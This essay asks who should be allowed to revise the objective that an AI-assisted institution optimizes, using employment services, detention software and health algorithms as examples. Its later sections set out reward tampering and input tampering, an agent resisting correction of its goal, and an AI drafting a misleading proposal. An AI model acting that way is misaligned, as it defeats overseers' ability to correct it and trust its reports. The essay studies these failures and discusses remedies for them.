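# Who should be allowed to revise the objective an AI-assisted institution optimizes

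## Why a measured objective needs a rule for changing it

Governments and company owners often steer an institution by setting it a numerical target. For example, a hospital might have to treat a certain share of patients within a set time, or an employment office might have to get a certain share of its clients into work. A target lets a legislature direct a large organisation without supervising every decision in it, and gives outsiders something to check. But somebody has to choose the target, and somebody will eventually want to change it. The people who understand it best are usually those whose budgets and reputations depend on it, so deciding who may change it is awkward.

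An *AI-assisted institution* is a public body or firm in which AI systems make, recommend or carry out a substantial share of decisions. Its *objective* is all that it has to achieve: a purpose, a measure, a target level, and any weights and limits. The *measure* is the statistic that stands for the purpose, along with its definition and collection method. The *target level* is the value the measure should reach. The *principal* is the person or body the institution acts for, such as a legislature or an owner. The *optimizer* is whoever gains or loses by the result, and may be managers, staff or an AI system.

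Public employment services, the agencies that help unemployed people find jobs, are already moving in this direction. According to the World Bank, nearly all of them use profiling models, which estimate how much help each jobseeker will need. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 32 services in the European network, 19 use AI in some form and eight named moving people off the register into employment as a main objective for 2025. The Flemish service uses AI to predict employment, and Finland expects to introduce an AI-based assessment of jobseekers' needs in 2027. Norway is more cautious and requires a counsellor to approve the category that software proposes for each jobseeker.

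### An invented employment service

Imagine a service with 10,000 clients, in which an AI system decides how much caseworker time each gets. After six months, 5,200 clients (52%) are in work. The legislature has set a target of 60%, so the service is 800 people short.

A job-placement agency with 5,200 of its 10,000 clients in work can meet a 60% target in three ways. It can place 800 more people, persuade the legislature to lower the target to 52%, which it already meets, or change what the measure counts. Suppose managers declare 1,600 clients "not job-ready" and remove them from the statistics. If 160 of those clients were in work, 5,040 of the remaining 8,400 are, which is exactly 60%, though nobody new has found a job. Removing any group that finds work less often than the average client raises the rate in the same way.

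Placing more people is much harder than issuing a memo with the new definition of "job-ready", which adds 7.4 points. *Who With Whom?* (2025), a study of algorithms that match jobseekers to caseworkers, calibrates its simulations to earlier results on French caseworkers. In the simulations, a jobseeker who scores below the median on the model's one characteristic gains two percentage points in the chance of finding a job within six months if the caseworker is one standard deviation better than average. A service cannot give everybody an above-average caseworker, so the gain from better matching across a whole caseload is likely to be smaller.

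The exclusion may still be right. Some of the 1,500 may be too ill to work, and counting them makes a service with many such clients look worse than its neighbour through no fault of its own. An outsider who sees only that the rate rose from 52% to 59.4% cannot tell whether the change made the measure fairer or hid poor performance.

### Why measures go bad

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more bluntly as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes of this failure, which often occur together.

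The simplest is *regressional*. An imperfect measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If true quality and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the best estimate for an employment office that scores ten points above average is that it is only five points better than average. This error is unavoidable with an inexact measure, though a careful reader can adjust for it.

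*Extremal* failure occurs when optimization pushes the measure beyond the range where anyone has observed its link with the goal. At a placement rate of 52%, a job within six months may be a fair sign that a client is better off, but at 90% it may only be a sign that the service pushes people into whatever work is available. *Causal* failure occurs when someone changes the measure, or something that influences it, without advancing the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades adds nothing to what they know, and a wage subsidy that ends the day after the six-month count would raise the placement rate but do almost nothing for the unemployed.

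All of these failures could occur even if everyone in the institution wanted exactly what the principal wants. *Adversarial* failure requires an agent with other goals who influences the measure knowing how the principal will use it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator matters for decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it. This kind of failure is the most relevant to amendment, because an optimizer with its own interests has a reason to want a say in how the measure is defined.

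El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If they are frequent enough, the highest scores come mostly from error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. When both have light tails, the earlier result still holds. They also give an example of over-optimization when the discrepancy has a heavy tail and the goal a light one.

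Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a legislature cannot use such results to work out how far it can safely push a measure. They argue that nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody knows the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They also demand a limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI systems, which goes well beyond what the theorems establish, since the proofs cover particular families of distributions. But they seem right that a legislature cannot know, when it adopts a measure, how long the measure will stay good. It should therefore have some way of replacing it.

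### Too rigid or too loose

An objective that can never change will gradually stop serving its purpose, but if it is easy to change, the people whose performance it measures will change it. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) follows two decades of measures in the American job-training programme for poor people, which had both problems.

Under a 1982 law, the programme was meant to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have been without training. Measuring that gain properly requires a control group. An experimental evaluation of 16 of the 620 training centres took seven years and cost over 21 million dollars by one estimate. The Department of Labor therefore settled for a cheaper measure, the share of trainees in work on the day the centre closed their case.

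Centres had some choice over the day on which they reported whether a trainee had a job. Under the programme's predecessor, they had kept some cases open for two or three years after last contact, so the department now required them to close any case after 90 days without training. Centres tended to close a case at once if the trainee had a job, and otherwise to leave it open until the ninetieth day in case the trainee found one. If they had been required to report on the last day of training, their employment rate would have been 20 percent lower on average. The centres that did this most also had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, which Courty and Marschke take as a sign that timing the closures used up resources that could have gone into training.

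In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment and earnings over the three months after closure. Nine of eleven administrators who answered a survey said their staff then began monitoring clients through those three months. Some staff pressed employers to keep clients on until the thirteenth week, and nobody called after that. A law that took effect in 2000 lengthened the period to six months and added a comparison of earnings before and after training.

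Nobody would want to have frozen the definition of 1982. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, that the programme's short-run measures had a weak and sometimes perverse relation to its long-run effects. (They also found that "cream-skimming", the practice of enrolling people who will do well anyway, made little difference to efficiency, so it would be wrong to assume that every distortion is expensive.)

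The department also judged centres by what they spent per trainee placed until 1990, when it dropped the measure, saying it discouraged longer training. But the vendors who sold the centres relatively expensive classroom courses had lobbied for the change. Courty and Marschke favour the official explanation, though they grant in a footnote that politics may have played a part. Quite possibly the measure was bad and removing it also benefited the vendors, so the decision alone can't show why the department made it.

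An optimizer that has no say over the definition can still be dishonest. In 2002 German employment offices said that they placed one client in two, but auditors found that the true figure was one in five, according to the German broadcaster DW's *Scandal in Germany's Labor Office* (2002). According to DW's *Jobs Fiasco Puzzles Germany* (2002), 70 percent of the placement statistics at five offices were false or improperly filed, and some offices reportedly recorded a success when a student took a Christmas job as Santa Claus. The auditors could challenge these figures because they had a definition of "placement" that the offices had not written. An office with the power to redefine the word could have counted such Christmas jobs legally.

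### What AI adds

All of this happened without AI. The most obvious thing AI changes is how strongly and quickly an institution can optimize its measure, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on this. In 2013 Karl Brenke of DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, relayed press reports that federal auditors had again criticised the German agencies because internal targets for placement rates had led staff to favour clients who were easy to place, while people with poor health or no qualifications waited a long time for an appointment. That neglect resulted from many caseworkers each deciding whom to see first. A system that assigns caseworker time for all 10,000 clients could produce the same neglect overnight, without anyone intending it.

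You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, put the general problem into a small model. Their subject is scientific publishing, but an employment office fits it well enough. Assessors check a fraction q of the work against the truth and judge the rest by appearances. A worker puts a share e of their effort into the real task and the remainder into looking good, for a payoff of

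f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f is the return on real work, with each extra bit of effort adding no more than the last, and γ is the return on appearances. As (1 − q)γ rises, real effort falls. Once it reaches f′(0), the return on the very first bit of real work, the best choice is to do none. AI tools raise γ, because they make appearances cheap. If auditors check one record in five and AI doubles γ, they have to check three in five merely to keep the temptation where it was. The model is a stylised one, and AI can also raise q if the auditors get it too, which is what You and colleagues recommend.

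Another difference is that part of the objective is now written in code. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) discusses tools that identify German jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment, defined in Germany as twelve months or more. The paper's formula gives full value to helping a person whose unemployment will reach that threshold and none to helping a person who will fall just short of it. Changing the twelve months to nine changes whom the service exists to help, and a legislature that wrote "long-term unemployed" into a statute may never hear of it. Omissions from the code matter as much. The matching algorithm in *Who With Whom?* minimizes one minus the probability of a job within six months, an expression that doesn't include pay or the length of the job.

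An AI system may itself be an adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a model optimizes too hard against a learned score. It left out adversarial failure because the models of the day were too weak for it, but warned that this could change. This has since changed. Maier and colleagues cite reasoning models that exploited flaws in a chess environment to register wins they could not get by legal play. Researchers use the term "reward tampering" for cases where a system raises its score by altering the scoring rule or the inputs to that rule instead of doing the task.

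But an AI system can get an easier target without touching the code, by proposing one. The system that allocates caseworker time holds the best data on which clients are "not job-ready", so managers will naturally ask it to draft the proposal. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), an essay on AI in public administration, warns that fluent and coherent text makes readers less sceptical even when it is wrong, and recommends keeping those who optimize a proxy apart from those who decide whether the results are acceptable. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), on AI in financial decisions, raises a related worry that when a model must comply with a policy and also interprets what compliance means, its regulatory language may accompany real compliance in normal conditions but not under stress. In the employment service, a proposal to exclude the 1,500 could get every figure right and still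 mislead by omitting that the number of people in work stays at 5,200.

### What a rule has to settle

Before anybody can say whether the managers were entitled to remove those 1,500 clients, a rule has to say what may change, and whether a new definition of "job-ready" is a change to the objective at all or a piece of housekeeping. If it is a change, some *amending body* needs the authority to make it, and the candidates include the service itself, the legislature and the clients. (Central bank mandates are the best-known attempt to divide such authority.)

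The timing of a revision also matters. Revising an objective in the fifth month, when the shortfall is already visible, differs from making the same revision before the year begins. The American training centres took advantage of timing. Those just above their standard at the end of the year tended to hold their unemployed trainees over into the next.

The rule also has to specify whose numbers the amending body will use, since the figure of 150 comes from the service's own files. And it has to specify whose advice that body may act on, since the system that has the most information about the 1,500 clients also scores better without them.

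## Finding every place where the objective can be changed

A rule about who may change an objective protects only the parts it names, so the first step is to list every place where the objective can be changed. The legislature behind the employment service may guard its 60% target closely and never learn that a line in a settings file determines which clients get most of the help.

The easiest way to list the places where an objective can be changed is to work backwards from a single decision. For a client who got two hours of a caseworker's time last month, this means asking what would have had to be different for her to get six. The answers include the law, staff guidance and several parts of the software that statutes rarely mention. The *training label* is the outcome that a model learns to predict from past cases. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what an AI system does into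 the score it is trained or set to maximize. A *threshold* is the score at which a prediction triggers an action, and a *prompt* is the written instruction that staff give a language model.

For each part, the inventory should record where it is, who can change it today, and whether an outsider would notice a change. The people who can change it are those with the password, even if the organisation chart gives that authority to someone else. The inventory below is for the invented service, which buys its software from an outside supplier.

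| Part | Where it stands | Who can change it today | Would an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: help unemployed people into suitable work | Statute | Legislature | Yes |
| Measure: share of clients in work after six months | Statistical handbook | The service's statistics unit | Only a reader of the handbook |
| Target level: 60% | Budget resolution | Legislature | Yes |
| People counted: "job-ready" clients | Internal memo | Managers | Only if the service publishes how many it left out |
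| Weights: placing someone after a year out of work counts one and a half times | Settings file | Technical staff | No |
| Limits: at least one appointment a month for every client | Staff rules and settings file | Managers and technical staff | Clients would, eventually |
| Training label: in work at six months | Supplier's data-preparation code | Supplier | No |
| Reward function: weighted placements per hour of caseworker time | Supplier's code | Supplier | No |
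| Prompt: instructions for drafting a client's action plan | Supplier's online console | Any administrator | No |
| Threshold: intensive help above a 50% risk of still being out of work at six months | Settings file | Technical staff | Caseworkers might, from their caseloads |
| Overrides: when a caseworker may depart from the software | Staff guidance | Heads of local offices | Only if someone counts them |

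The legislature controls two of the eleven parts. This list is incomplete, because the language model that drafts the action plans also follows its developer's governing document, which the service cannot edit.

Setting a decision threshold can also set policy. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) gives the example of a bank's fraud detector. If declining a good payment costs *a* and approving a fraudulent one costs *b*, the detector should decline a payment whenever the probability of fraud exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 1, the threshold is about 9%. Each threshold also implies a ratio of costs, so anyone who sets the threshold sets that ratio, whether or not they realize it.

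By the same formula, a 50% threshold in the employment service implies that failing to help a client who needed it is as bad as helping one who would have found work anyway. Suppose a technician raises the threshold to 75% because caseworkers are overstretched. Helping someone unnecessarily then counts as three times as bad as missing someone who needed help. If 4,600 clients are above the first threshold and 1,900 are above the second, 2,700 people lose intensive help, while the official target remains 60%.

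Weights and overrides interact in a less obvious way. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, also take an employment service as their example. They suppose that a strategist, such as a minister, chooses the algorithm *A* that maximizes

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A),

where g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each w is the importance of that statistic. (Organ allocation schemes use weights too.) But caseworkers make the final decisions. If they can override the software freely, the strategist has no control over the objective that the service actually pursues. Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that, even if caseworkers may alter only a small fraction of recommendations, there are cases in which a strategist who ignores them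 picks the wrong algorithm. The proof shows only that this can happen. Still, it is reason enough to put the override rules in the inventory.

Many real public bodies could not have filled in this table. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 American states for records about six algorithmic programmes. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most had no record of what problems the models were supposed to address or how to measure success.

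### A label that stood in for need

The best-known case of a label not matching its purpose comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes commercial software that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The software did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient would cost, which seemed a reasonable sign of need because sick people tend to use more care.

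The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same risk score, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. The hospital's programme automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for possible enrolment. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year, in part because they had poorer access to it, so the software ranked them as less needy. A check of the software's cost predictions would have found little wrong, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs.

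In one simulation, the researchers moved sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones until the gap closed, which raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the software's manufacturer, they then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

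Nothing in the study suggests that anyone at the hospital decided to give less help to equally sick Black patients. The software was meant to find people who needed care, but its label was cost from the start.

The employment service's supplier could make a similar swap in an afternoon. Tax records show who is in work but arrive months late, while the unemployment register shows immediately who has left it. The supplier might change the label to "left the register" to train the model on fresher data. If 5,200 clients left because they found jobs and another 900 left because they fell ill, moved away or gave up, nearly 15% of the model's examples of success would be people without work. The official placement rate would still come from tax records, so it would not reveal the problem at first.

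### A change of policy in the detention software

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains migrants in the United States, has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012. The tool scores each person's flight risk and danger to the public and recommends what to do with them. An officer and a supervisor then decide.

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor (Hausman 2025, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*). ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

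Reuters reported the change the following year, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent agency, told Quartz that it had removed the option to recommend release in order to match an executive order on border security, as reported in *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*. The president had therefore formally decided to detain more people, but ICE did not announce that its tool for assessing individual risk could no longer recommend anyone for release.

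The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes a news report in which an ICE spokesman noted that staff could still override the tool. In practice, staff seldom overrode it. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the change and found that the chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers rejected recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of those to detain. Human review offers little protection against a software change when reviewers override the software only in the direction of that change.

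The complaint also links the change to an increase in detentions of people without a criminal history. The number ICE booked into detention tripled in 2017, to more than 43,000. A yearly total can't separate the software's effect from that of everything else a new administration did that year. Hausman's comparison before and after a single date is much better evidence, though he could not tell how much of the fall came from new flight-risk scores and how much from the new recommendations.

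ICE had already revised the tool more quietly. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes new scoring rules introduced in January 2014 and February 2015. The agency changed the scores for certain crimes and the thresholds between risk levels, so that characteristics it had rated as low danger became moderate. It also narrowed the categories for which the tool would recommend release or bond. One aim was to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool, by bringing its scores closer to the staff's usual decisions.

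These changes were in business rules and spreadsheets. When Evans, Koulish and others first requested them under freedom of information law, the department replied that it had "no records responsive". They obtained the method only after four years and a lawsuit. They also asked for the evidence behind the changes and received none. Evans and Koulish are fierce critics of immigration detention and were plaintiffs in the case, but the scoring rules they describe are the department's own.

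### Treating design choices as policy

Mulligan and Bamberger explain why choices like these often escape scrutiny. When an American agency makes policy, administrative law generally requires it to give reasons, draw on expertise and let the public take part. When it buys software, it instead follows procurement law, which is about price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. An agency that buys a finished system can therefore acquire a policy without debating it.

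Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of a system that the Department of Agriculture used to look for fraud in the food stamp programme. In 2002, the department used its results to bar several grocery shops that served East African Muslims. The signs of fraud included large purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. But the women who used these shops often came in groups, ordered meat by the dollar, and might spend $150 on a whole goat to freeze. Choosing between one model of normal shopping for everybody and different models for different communities was a policy decision, and Mulligan and Bamberger think agencies should treat it as one.

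They would require agencies to make a reasoned, documented decision whenever a design choice limits their later discretion or a choice between methods depends on values. They also want "contestable design", software that exposes the values built into it and prompts people to question them. By contrast, the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, has called its own predictive models internal enforcement policy that needs no public comment.

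In *A Tale of Two Automated States*, Bello y Villarino (2023) argues that an AI system that recommends policies needs an explicit objective, and that a court can check this objective against the law. A minister can pursue a mixture of aims without spelling them out, so it is hard for a court to say whether a decision served them. Bello y Villarino arranges objectives in three levels: constitutional and other basic legal norms, priorities from higher up in government, and the aims of the particular decision-maker. Each level binds those below it. On this view, an employment service whose statute covers all unemployed people could not adopt a reward function that gives no credit for helping those over 60, however much that improved the placement rate.

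He also gives a good reason to be careful with limits. Suppose one school policy would raise results by 10% for rich and poor pupils alike, and another would raise them by 7% for the rich and 9% for the poor. Software with a strict instruction to reduce inequality will offer only the second, although every pupil does better under the first. He would rather it showed both and marked the first as breaking the instruction, so that officials could perhaps choose it and tackle inequality by other means. An inventory of limits should therefore note which ones hide options from the people in charge.

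Aldridge and Krawciw make the most direct proposal, which is that institutions should review, approve and track versions of a reward function as they do with their written risk policies. For a fraud detector, the bank would write down the two costs behind the threshold, and people outside the team responsible for the model's accuracy would approve them before launch and at each retraining. The bank would also check whether wrong refusals fall more heavily on legally protected groups. Aldridge and Krawciw work at private firms and have tested parts of their framework only on synthetic data, so nobody yet knows how well such reviews would work in a real institution. Review of any kind seems far from universal in their field, since 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal governance policy.

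### Tuning and amending

Exempting everything that looks technical from hearings would be worse than requiring too many, because the detention tool's thresholds looked technical and would have been exempt. Still, any technical team would object that it can't hold a hearing every time it adjusts a setting. A system that retrains every month would need twelve a year, and large models contain far too many learned numbers for anyone to approve one by one. Bello y Villarino shares the concern and warns that treating every automated system as a potential policy tool could bring excessive administrative control over policy-making.

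One workable way to distinguish amendments to the objective from tuning is to score a set of finished cases with known outcomes under both the old and new settings. If any outcome gets a different score, or the measure covers different people, the change is an amendment because it alters what the institution is trying to achieve. If every outcome scores the same and the software only predicts or schedules better, the change is tuning.

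This answers most of the objection, because almost all changes to the numbers inside a model count as tuning. Retraining the employment model on newer records with the same label is tuning, and so is fixing a bug that crashed the scheduler. Switching the label from "in work" to "left the register" is an amendment, because the 900 people who left without a job now count as successes. The memo on "job-ready" clients is also an amendment. A new threshold would pass as tuning unless the service has written down the ratio of costs behind it, which is a good reason to follow Aldridge and Krawciw and record that ratio.

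This test can miss important changes, because a retrained model can treat people very differently even when its label and costs are the same. Aldridge and Krawciw simulate a fraud detector that, after retraining, starts using a feature that is unrelated to fraud but stands in for a protected characteristic. One group now gets more refusals, though nobody has altered the objective. So the service also needs an alarm based on effects. For example, any update that changes the treatment of more than 5% of past clients, or clearly worsens the position of a protected group, could go to the amending body before it goes live. The 5% is arbitrary, and a service would have to find its own figure by experience. The service should compare each update with the last version the amending body approved, because if each update only has to resemble the one before, ten small changes can add up to a large one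 that no one approved.

Some amendments are too routine to need approval each time. The amending body could let technical staff move the threshold between 45% and 55% as caseloads rise and fall, but require approval for a move to 75%. Within the permitted range, wasted help would count about 0.8 to 1.2 times as much as a missed client. The team that makes a change shouldn't make the final decision on whether it counts as routine tuning, since calling it tuning is the easiest way to avoid review.

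### The records to keep

Complaints will not reveal silent revisions, so the institution has to keep evidence of them itself. France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, reports in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) that it receives relatively few complaints about algorithms. It explains that people object to the outcome of a decision because they cannot see the process behind it. An unemployed woman who gets two hours of help cannot know that she would have got six under last month's threshold.

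The first record is a version history for every row of the inventory. It shows the old and new wording or value, the date, who made the change and why. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend keeping the history of the costs separate from the history of the model. If they share one log, a shift in policy can look like a routine software update. The service will have this history for the parts in the supplier's code only if the contract requires it.

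Each part also needs a named owner, who must be able to explain its current value and answer for any change. Ownership does not include the authority to amend. For example, the owner of the training label might be a senior statistician who may not alter it but must know if the supplier does. The Australian Government's *Accountability* guidance similarly asks agencies to consider what records to keep of a decision-maker's reasoning, and what review and acceptance testing to apply when the use of an AI system changes.

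The most informative record is a re-run of past cases under the old and new objectives. For the "job-ready" memo, the re-run would have shown the placement rate rising without anyone new being in work. For the threshold, it would have listed the 2,700 clients due to lose help, and the service could have checked how many were disabled or over 50. The record should score both runs on both objectives, because a new objective will look good by its own standard. Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge a version of this problem in their own monitor, which reacts too weakly to customers' losses if the bank has priced those losses too low.

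Re-running decisions can also catch undeclared changes. Aldridge and Krawciw planted a change in the behaviour of a simulated trading system and compared two monitors. The one that could send the system new queries raised an alarm after 7 periods, while the one that only read the system's recorded decisions took 55.

A re-run is seriously limited because it shows whom the software would have helped, but not whether the people it passed over the first time would have found jobs with more help. If the supplier retires the old model before the service has saved its recommendations, the service also has nothing to compare the new model with.

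## Why an optimizer tries to change its objective or to protect it

An employment service that gets "job-ready" defined more narrowly raises its score without finding anyone a job, so it has an obvious reason to lobby for the change. Less obviously, a service with no interest in an easier target may still fight to keep its current target, even when the legislature offers a better one. The clearest account of both motives comes from research on *reinforcement learning*, a way of training AI systems in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and comes to favour whatever brings more reward. Researchers in this field call anything that chooses actions to raise a score an *agent*. The agents they study are more single-minded than most real people or programs, which makes the motives easier to see.

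### Which reward function counts

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward function that people intended from the one that a computer actually applies, which may change over time. Let Sₜ be the state of the world in year t (for the service, which clients have jobs). Let Θₜ, the Greek letter theta, be the reward function in force that year, and let R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the reward it gives for that state. At the end of year k, a standard agent chooses its actions to maximize

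R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

where m is the last year that counts. The agent can make this sum larger by bringing about better states or by bringing about more generous reward functions, and nothing in the formula favours the better states.

An agent that influences its reward function is engaged in *reward function tampering* if it breaks a condition that people relied on when they set the function up. They usually assume that the agent will not change the source code or interfere with the feedback they use to correct the function. By this definition, whether an employment service's lobbying is tampering depends on what the legislature assumed when it set the objective. An amendment rule puts such conditions in writing.

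Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different kind of agent in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite their own code. It judges every future year by the function in force today:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Only the subscript on Θ has changed. This *current-function agent* gains nothing if next year's function assigns higher values, because that function does not appear in its sum.

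Everitt and colleagues compare a standard agent with a current-function agent in a small simulated world, where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also flip the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares. The standard agent uses the squares to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. A current-function agent that foresees the correction doesn't use the squares, but it also walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks.

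### Three years at the employment service

Of the employment service's 10,000 clients, 52% are in work. Suppose that lobbying for the narrower definition takes staff away from clients and lowers that rate by 2 points, or 200 placements, in the first year. From the second year, the legislature excludes 1,500 clients from the count, 150 of whom have jobs. The rate is then 5,050 out of 8,500, or 59.4%.

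| What the service does | By the definition in force each year | By today's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 52 + 52 + 52 = 156 | 52 + 52 + 52 = 156 |
| Lobbies for the narrower definition | 50 + 59.4 + 59.4 = 168.8 | 50 + 52 + 52 = 154 |

A standard agent uses the middle column, so it lobbies. If the chance of success is p, lobbying has an expected score of 154 + 14.8p, which is higher than the score for honest work once p is above about 13.5%. A current-function agent uses the right-hand column, so it does not lobby.

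Lobbying looks good in the middle column only because that column mixes two definitions. If the narrower definition applied throughout, honest work would score 178.2 and lobbying about 175.9, because the placements lost in the first year count under that definition too. The standard agent therefore picks an option that is worse under both the old definition and the new one.

Suppose the legislature proposes a better measure, such as the share of clients who find a job and keep it for a year. The service would put more effort into lasting jobs and less into quick ones, and the old six-month rate would fall to 47%. Under the current measure, accepting the reform scores 52 + 47 + 47 = 146. Blocking it, which again lowers the first year's rate by 2 points, scores 50 + 52 + 52 = 154, so the current-function agent blocks the reform. It would try to do so even if the attempt had only a little over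 a 20% chance of success.

The standard agent also resists reforms, but only those that would lower its score. It accepts any new measure on which it expects to do better. The current-function agent resists any new measure that would divert effort from the present one, even if it would score much higher on the new measure.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent has reason to resist a new goal even if it knows its programmers meant to give it that goal, because accepting the change is still a loss by its present goal. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive. They doubt that penalties for deception would help much, because the agent would still gain by finding ways to influence its programmers that the penalties don't cover.

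None of this proves that a given system will lobby to change its objective or resist changes to it. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams, which can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists. Experiments are needed to find out what real models do.

### Tampering with the inputs

A reward function is computed from records of the world, so an agent can raise its score by corrupting the records instead of changing the world. Everitt and colleagues call this *input tampering*. One of their examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of the diamond world, the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

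The function rewards an observation Oₜ rather than the state Sₜ, and the agent changes the relation between the two. At the employment service, somebody could enter 800 false placements each year. The register would then show 6,000 of 10,000 clients in work, and the three-year score would be 180. The definition of "job-ready" would not change, so a current-function agent has as much reason to do this as a standard one. German employment offices produced false placement figures in 2002 without changing the definition.

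Placing clients in jobs that end the day after the count changes neither the rule nor the records. Everitt and colleagues treat it as gaming a badly chosen function, and their remedies for tampering do not address it.

They discuss two remedies for corrupted inputs. The reward function can take into account the whole history of what the agent observed and did, and give no reward for a placement that appears in the register without anything in that history to explain it. Or it can reward the agent according to the agent's own estimate of the state, an idea from Bill Hibbard. If the agent's internal model still has 5,200 people in work, adding 800 false entries to the register doesn't increase the reward. But this works only if the function can read that internal model correctly and the incoming evidence sometimes reveals the truth. An employment service that never hears from clients after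 they leave has no such evidence.

### Planning as if the function will stay

A small change to the current-function agent removes its reason to resist a new objective. The modified agent still judges the future by its current function, but plans as though that function will also guide its later choices. When it receives a new function, it switches to that one and plans the same way. Everitt and colleagues take the idea from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

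In the employment service, such an agent expects to score 156 from honest work, whether or not the legislature is preparing a reform. Lobbying for the narrower definition would score 154. Blocking the better measure would also score 154, because it loses 2 points and, in the agent's planning, prevents nothing, so the agent does neither. In the diamond world, it walks past the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

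The drawback is that the agent cannot prepare for a change to its objective. If the legislature announces in January that only year-long jobs will count from next January, the agent may still sign a two-year contract with a supplier of short-term work. It also will not defend its objective. If a vendor or an intruder replaces the objective with a worse one, the agent will pursue the new one just as diligently. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the objective from accidents or to let users change it.

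The result also assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fits a public body badly, because legislators, employers and newspapers can all read an employment service's objective. Suppose the legislature pays for more caseworkers because it sees a headline rate of 59.4%, and the caseworkers raise the true rate to 54%. Lobbying then scores 50 + 54 + 54 = 158 by today's definition, which is more than honest work scores. So an agent that plans as if its own reward function will never change can still have a reason to change it, if other people react to the change.

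### Compensating the agent for a change

Another approach compensates the agent for what it loses. Accepting the better measure lowers the service's score by today's definition from 156 to 146. With 10 points of compensation, the agent scores 156 if it accepts and 154 if it blocks, so it accepts.

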